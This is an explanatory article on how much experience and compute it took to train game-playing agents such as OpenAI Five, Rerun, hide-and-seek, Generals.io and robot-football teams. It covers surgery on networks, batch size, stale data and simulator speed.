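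Newer and faster models may do much better than those in ROAR and ALEM, most of which date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. GPT-6.1-sol is the most recent model in any of these studies, and it played alone. The proposed League of Legends match between Grok 5 and T1 would test a general model in a real-time team game against the best human players. Comparing language-model teams with trained teams would require both to play the same game without pauses. None of these studies has done that with a leading language model and a team trained to the level of OpenAI Five.

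## What the training cost

The agents in the famous matches learned from far more play than anyone could fit into a lifetime. The cost of training them is roughly

cost = number of steps × (simulating a step + choosing the actions + learning from it).

The number of steps depends mainly on the task and the learning method, and the cost of each step mainly on hardware and software.

The table compares the older systems with two from 2026. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a fast two-player strategy game. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2D-RL*, trained full teams in simulated robot football.

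| System | Experience | Computation or hardware | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | 2 billion steps for each of 30 agents | 1,920 games in parallel; training hardware not in the preprint | Not in the preprint |
| OpenAI Five | 7–22 trillion steps (estimate) | 770 PFlop/s-days; roughly 1,000–3,000 GPUs and 80,000–172,800 CPUs | 180 days of training over ten months |
| Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent | 1.7 trillion steps (estimate) | 150 PFlop/s-days; 1,024 GPUs and 51,200 CPUs | About two months |
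| Hide-and-seek, up to the fourth strategy | 31.7 billion steps (132.3 million games) | Rapid, the training system OpenAI also used for Dota 2 | 34 hours |
| Generals.io, one against one | 41 billion turns (estimate) | 4 GPUs | 7 days |
| R2D-RL, eleven against eleven | 30 million steps | 2 games in parallel | Probably over two days (estimate) |

The estimates of experience come from the published batch sizes and numbers of updates. Rerun, for example, went through at least 54,000 rounds of 32 updates. Each update used 983,040 steps, for a total of 1.7 trillion steps. One team would need more than 7,000 years to play that much Dota 2. The range for OpenAI Five is wide because its batch size varied.

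The meaning of a step also differs between games. In Capture the Flag it is one agent's decision, while in Dota 2 it covers all five heroes on a side, so the network runs five times per step.

Jaderberg and colleagues report about 450,000 games for each Capture the Flag agent, or just over four years of play. With four agents in each match, the population played about 3.4 million matches. Each of the 1,920 parallel processes would have needed about six days to play its share at normal speed, but the preprint does not give the games' actual speed.

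### OpenAI Five and Rerun

A PFlop/s-day is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. By the time it beat the world champions, OpenAI Five had therefore used

770 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations.

The figure of 770 PFlop/s-days covers only the GPUs that adjusted the network, which accounted for about 30% of the spending. According to Berner and colleagues, another 30% went on GPUs that ran the network to choose actions, 30% on CPUs that ran the games, and 10% on everything else. The whole training run therefore cost more than three times as much as the GPUs that the figure covers. The figure also leaves out small experiments and false starts, and Berner and colleagues give no total in dollars.

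After the championship match, OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch, using the final version of the game and the final network design. Training Rerun used 150 PFlop/s-days of compute (about 1.3 × 10²² operations), a fifth of the total used to train the original. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

Most of the difference of 620 PFlop/s-days went into development. OpenAI Five had spent months learning older versions of the game, at first with a much smaller network, while its designers tried different training settings. OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because Rerun's environment and settings came from that work. The 770 PFlop/s-days are therefore closer to the compute needed to develop the agent the first time, since the 150 cover only repeating the result once OpenAI knew how.

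The repeat also had a setback with one item, the Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies, where either team can pick it up. The new agents' rating fell when they began to use the Rapier, and resumed rising only when the researchers repeated the experiment without it. The original agents had received the Rapier only after they were sharing all their rewards. Berner and colleagues suspect that with less sharing, an item that changes hands made individual rewards too erratic to learn from.

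Rerun made most of its progress early, reaching a TrueSkill of 210 in 13 days, 232 in 20 days and 258 in 42 days. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions was rated 254, so a third of Rerun's training time would have produced a competent team that lost to that version nearly every time.

### Changing a network without starting again

Valve, which makes Dota 2, kept updating the game during the ten months of training, and OpenAI kept adding inputs, items and actions. The old network often didn't fit the changed setup. If OpenAI had started again after each of twenty major changes, and each restart had taken two months, the project would have taken 40 months, although OpenAI would probably have made fewer changes.

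Instead, OpenAI altered the trained network so that it fitted the new design but at first behaved as before. Berner and colleagues call this surgery. Suppose one layer of the network computes z = Wy from its inputs y, and the designers add new inputs y_new. They set the weights of the new inputs to zero, so

z = Wy + 0 · y_new = Wy.

New inputs to the network start with zero weights, so its behaviour stays the same until training changes those weights, which it will do if the inputs are useful. To add units inside the network, OpenAI gave random weights to the connections leading into them, so that the units would differ, and zero weights to the connections leading out.

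This method does not work for the network's memory, whose units feed back into one another. With zero weights, the new memory units would all have stayed identical, and with ordinary random weights they would have disrupted the old ones. OpenAI therefore used small random weights when it doubled the memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating.

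New actions caused a different problem. OpenAI let the network decide when to use "buyback", which means paying gold to revive a dead hero immediately. The network was initially worse at this than the hand-written rule it replaced. The agents then adapted their whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and their play deteriorated. OpenAI learned to introduce such changes gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%, and to go back and raise it more slowly if the agents' rating fell.

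OpenAI carried out over twenty surgeries on OpenAI Five, along with many failed attempts. A surgery adapts a trained agent to a change in its model or environment so that training doesn't have to restart. This let OpenAI Five move to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before its match against the champions. But OpenAI Five eventually levelled off below the strength reached by Rerun, an agent trained from scratch in the final environment.

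The network also accumulated leftover parts, because surgery could add parts much more easily than remove them. One was a set of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment with team spirit, which set how far the heroes shared their rewards. A team member discovered by accident that setting all 128 to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe training missed this improvement because the change raised the chance of winning but left the total reward about the same.

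### The price of more heroes

Berner and colleagues trained agents on a small scale with different numbers of heroes to estimate how much training a pool of more than 17 would have needed. With 80 heroes, the agents learned about 0.8 times as fast as with 17, so they needed 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long to reach the same rating, though Berner and colleagues put the extra time at about 20%. If the same ratio held for a full training run, an agent like Rerun would need about 190 PFlop/s-days to learn 80 heroes, instead of 150 for 17.

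The test even somewhat favoured agents trained on smaller hero pools. All the agents were tested with the same five heroes, and agents with fewer heroes to learn had practised more with these five.

However, the experiment covered only early training, when agents are still learning skills that most heroes share. The differences between heroes and the ways they combine may matter more at a professional level. Tencent's work on Honor of Kings suggests that a larger hero pool can slow training at that level, since its 40-hero agents learned much more slowly without specialist teachers.

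### Batch size

A batch is the experience the training program uses to calculate one adjustment to the network. A larger batch makes the adjustment more reliable, but more processors are needed to produce and handle it in the same time. If a batch eight times as large made training eight times as fast, the total computation would stay the same.

In Dota 2 the gain was smaller. Berner and colleagues compared a batch of 123,000 steps with Rerun's batch of 983,000. The larger batch used eight times as much computation for each update and reached a TrueSkill of 175 in about 2.5 times fewer updates. The total computation needed to reach that level was therefore

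8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times as much.

Berner and colleagues estimate from this that training Rerun with the smaller batch would have taken five months instead of two. If the early ratio had held throughout, OpenAI would have used about three times as much computation to save three months.

This speedup may have taken less extra compute than estimated. Large batches helped more at a rating of 175 than at 100, both early in training, and Berner and colleagues think the advantage may keep growing as the problem gets harder. They also used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have put some sizes at a disadvantage.

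In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues found that batches could also be too small. With their standard batch of 64,000 pieces of experience, each ten steps long, the agents took 34 hours to reach the fourth strategy, in which the hiders lock the ramps away. With batches of 32,000, they needed about the same number of games but more time, and with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached that strategy.

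A group with less hardware can still collect a large batch, but it has to wait longer for each update. OpenAI's system simulated about 260,000 steps of hide-and-seek a second. At a tenth of that speed, the agents would take about two weeks to reach the fourth strategy instead of 34 hours.

### Old and reused data

OpenAI's training method works best on data from the current version of the agent, which is hard to arrange in Dota 2 because a training game could last two hours. At first, OpenAI's machines finished each game before sending its data for training. By then the network had often changed thousands of times, and the adjustments calculated from the old data were frequently useless or harmful.

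Berner and colleagues measure the problem as staleness, the number of versions between the agent that produced the data and the one now being trained. A staleness of about eight versions slowed learning considerably, although it corresponds to a delay of only a few minutes. In the final system, the machines sent in data after every 34 seconds of play and fetched a new version of the agent about once a minute, which kept staleness between 0 and 1.

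OpenAI could have avoided staleness completely by making the learning and playing machines wait for each other. Agents trained this way needed about the same number of updates to reach a rating of 150, but almost three times as many hours.

In OpenAI's experiments, using each piece of data two or three times on average halved the speed of learning, though reuse might seem an obvious way to save on simulation. One run had only an eighth of the usual number of machines playing games, so it used each piece about six times. Its rating levelled off below 75, well short of a simple scripted bot's.

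Agents learned slightly faster still when the machines produced almost twice as much data as the training program could use. The extra data reduced repetition. The program picked data at random, so even when it used each piece once on average, it used some pieces several times and others never.

These experiments covered about the first week of small-scale training, and Berner and colleagues ran most settings only once. But the effects of reusing experience were large compared with the usual variation between runs of about two rating points. These effects help explain why the agents needed so much experience, since they could learn little more from a situation after its first use in training.

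OpenAI reduced the computation needed for each step by giving its agents a list of facts about the game instead of the screen image. Berner and colleagues say that drawing every frame would have required many times more computation.

### Superhuman play from four GPUs

In Generals.io, two players expand their territory on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and try to capture each other's base. Each sees only their own squares and the adjacent ones. Both move at the same time, once every half second.

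Straka and colleagues trained their agent by self-play against its current version, without human games or a pool of past opponents. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. During two months on the game's public server in 2026, the agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18, including some later games. It played on a laptop without a GPU and took about 32 milliseconds to choose a move.

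Training the Generals.io agent took 672 GPU-hours, or 28 GPU-days. Rerun, which plays Dota 2, used roughly 56,000 GPU-days, about 2,000 times as many, in addition to its CPUs. The GPUs of 2026 are much faster than those of 2019, and Generals.io is a far simpler game than Dota 2, so this ratio doesn't measure how much more efficient learning has become. The Generals.io agent also had no teammates, so its success isn't evidence of how much compute it takes to learn teamwork.

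As with OpenAI Five, the final training run used only part of the total compute. The experiments that Straka and colleagues list used 3,550 GPU-hours, and the final agent accounted for 19% of them.

On a machine with 64 processor threads, Straka and colleagues' new simulator runs 684,000 turns a second, compared with 8,800 for an earlier simulator of the same game. On a single GPU, it runs up to 262,144 games in parallel and reaches 42.8 million turns a second. It can also run two-against-two games, at 18.6 million turns a second, but the researchers have not yet trained agents for them.

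At its top speed, the simulator could produce all 41 billion turns of the agent's training in about 16 minutes. The training took a week on four GPUs, so nearly all the time went on choosing moves and learning from them, and a faster simulator would have saved almost none of it.

Straka and colleagues cut the time for each round of training by about half by keeping only the quarter of the data in which results differed most from the value function's predictions. They did this because many turns come from games that are already decided, and the agent learns little from them.

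In a separate experiment, agents that trained on a quarter, half or three-quarters of the data were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger after 24 hours than agents that used all of it, but about equally strong after the same number of turns. The method reduced the time spent learning from each turn, but did not clearly reduce the number of turns an agent needed.

Other measures did make better use of experience. An untrained agent moves at random and hardly ever finds a distant enemy base, so in the first training games the two bases were only two to six squares apart. The program increased the distance as the agent improved. In another experiment, extra rewards for having more territory and a larger army gave agents an average lead of 150 Elo points after a day of training. After two days the lead had fallen to about 90, and the final agent was trained without these rewards.

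Straka and colleagues improved their agent with almost no extra computation by using a running average of roughly the last 1,000 versions of the network instead of the latest one. After the early stages of training, the average was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version, which corresponds to an expected score of 59%.

### Thirty million steps of robot football

Simulation is still slow in many other games. R2D-RL connects learning programs to the RoboCup simulator for two-dimensional, eleven-a-side football. Qin and colleagues trained teams in it for 30 million steps, or about 10,000 matches, against HELIOS-base, a team that follows hand-written rules. The players could choose from ready-made actions such as passing, shooting and dribbling.

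| Team playing against HELIOS-base | Average goal difference |
|---|---|
| Trained with IPPO | −12.7 |
| Trained with MAPPO | −12.8 |
| Random choice among the permitted actions | −19.5 |
| Trained with QMIX | −22.8 |

In 150 test matches, the IPPO teams scored three goals, the MAPPO teams two and the QMIX teams none. In separate matches, HELIOS-base was about even against itself.

The same methods did better in small attacking exercises, where the players trained for five million steps. With an extra reward and a restricted choice of actions, the MAPPO attackers scored in 71% of attempts in an exercise about supporting a teammate, 51% in one about finding a passing lane, and 31% against a compact defence. Success fell as the exercises demanded more coordination, but defensive pressure also increased.

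Thirty million steps, or about five weeks of continuous football, is a small amount of training for a full team. Compared with that figure, the hide-and-seek agents needed about 1,000 times as many steps to reach their fourth strategy, and the agents that learned to cook in many different kitchens trained for 100 times as many.

The training budget was small partly because the simulator, which was built for competitions, is slow. Every match needs a server, 22 separate player programs, a coach and a trainer. With 12 matches in parallel, MAPPO training ran at 155 steps a second. At that speed, the 31.7 billion steps of hide-and-seek training would take six and a half years.

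Even if simulation took no time, MAPPO training would be only about 1.6 times as fast. With players choosing at random and no learning, the same set-up ran at 427 steps a second, or about 2.3 milliseconds a step. A step of MAPPO training took about 6.5 milliseconds, so running the networks and learning took up most of the time. Free simulation would also have cut OpenAI's spending on Dota 2 by only 30%, the share that went on running the games.

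More training steps may not be enough either. All eleven players received the same reward, which makes it hard to tell whose actions earned it. The teams rarely scored, so their rewards for goals consisted almost entirely of penalties for conceding. Qin and colleagues added a reward for moving the ball to more promising parts of the pitch, but in the test matches it made up less than 0.3% of the combined size of all rewards and penalties.

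OpenAI's Dota 2 agents learned from wins and losses alone, given enough games. To find out whether more play would also be enough in robot football, researchers would have to train the same teams for much longer and compare them with teams trained for the same number of steps using individual credit.
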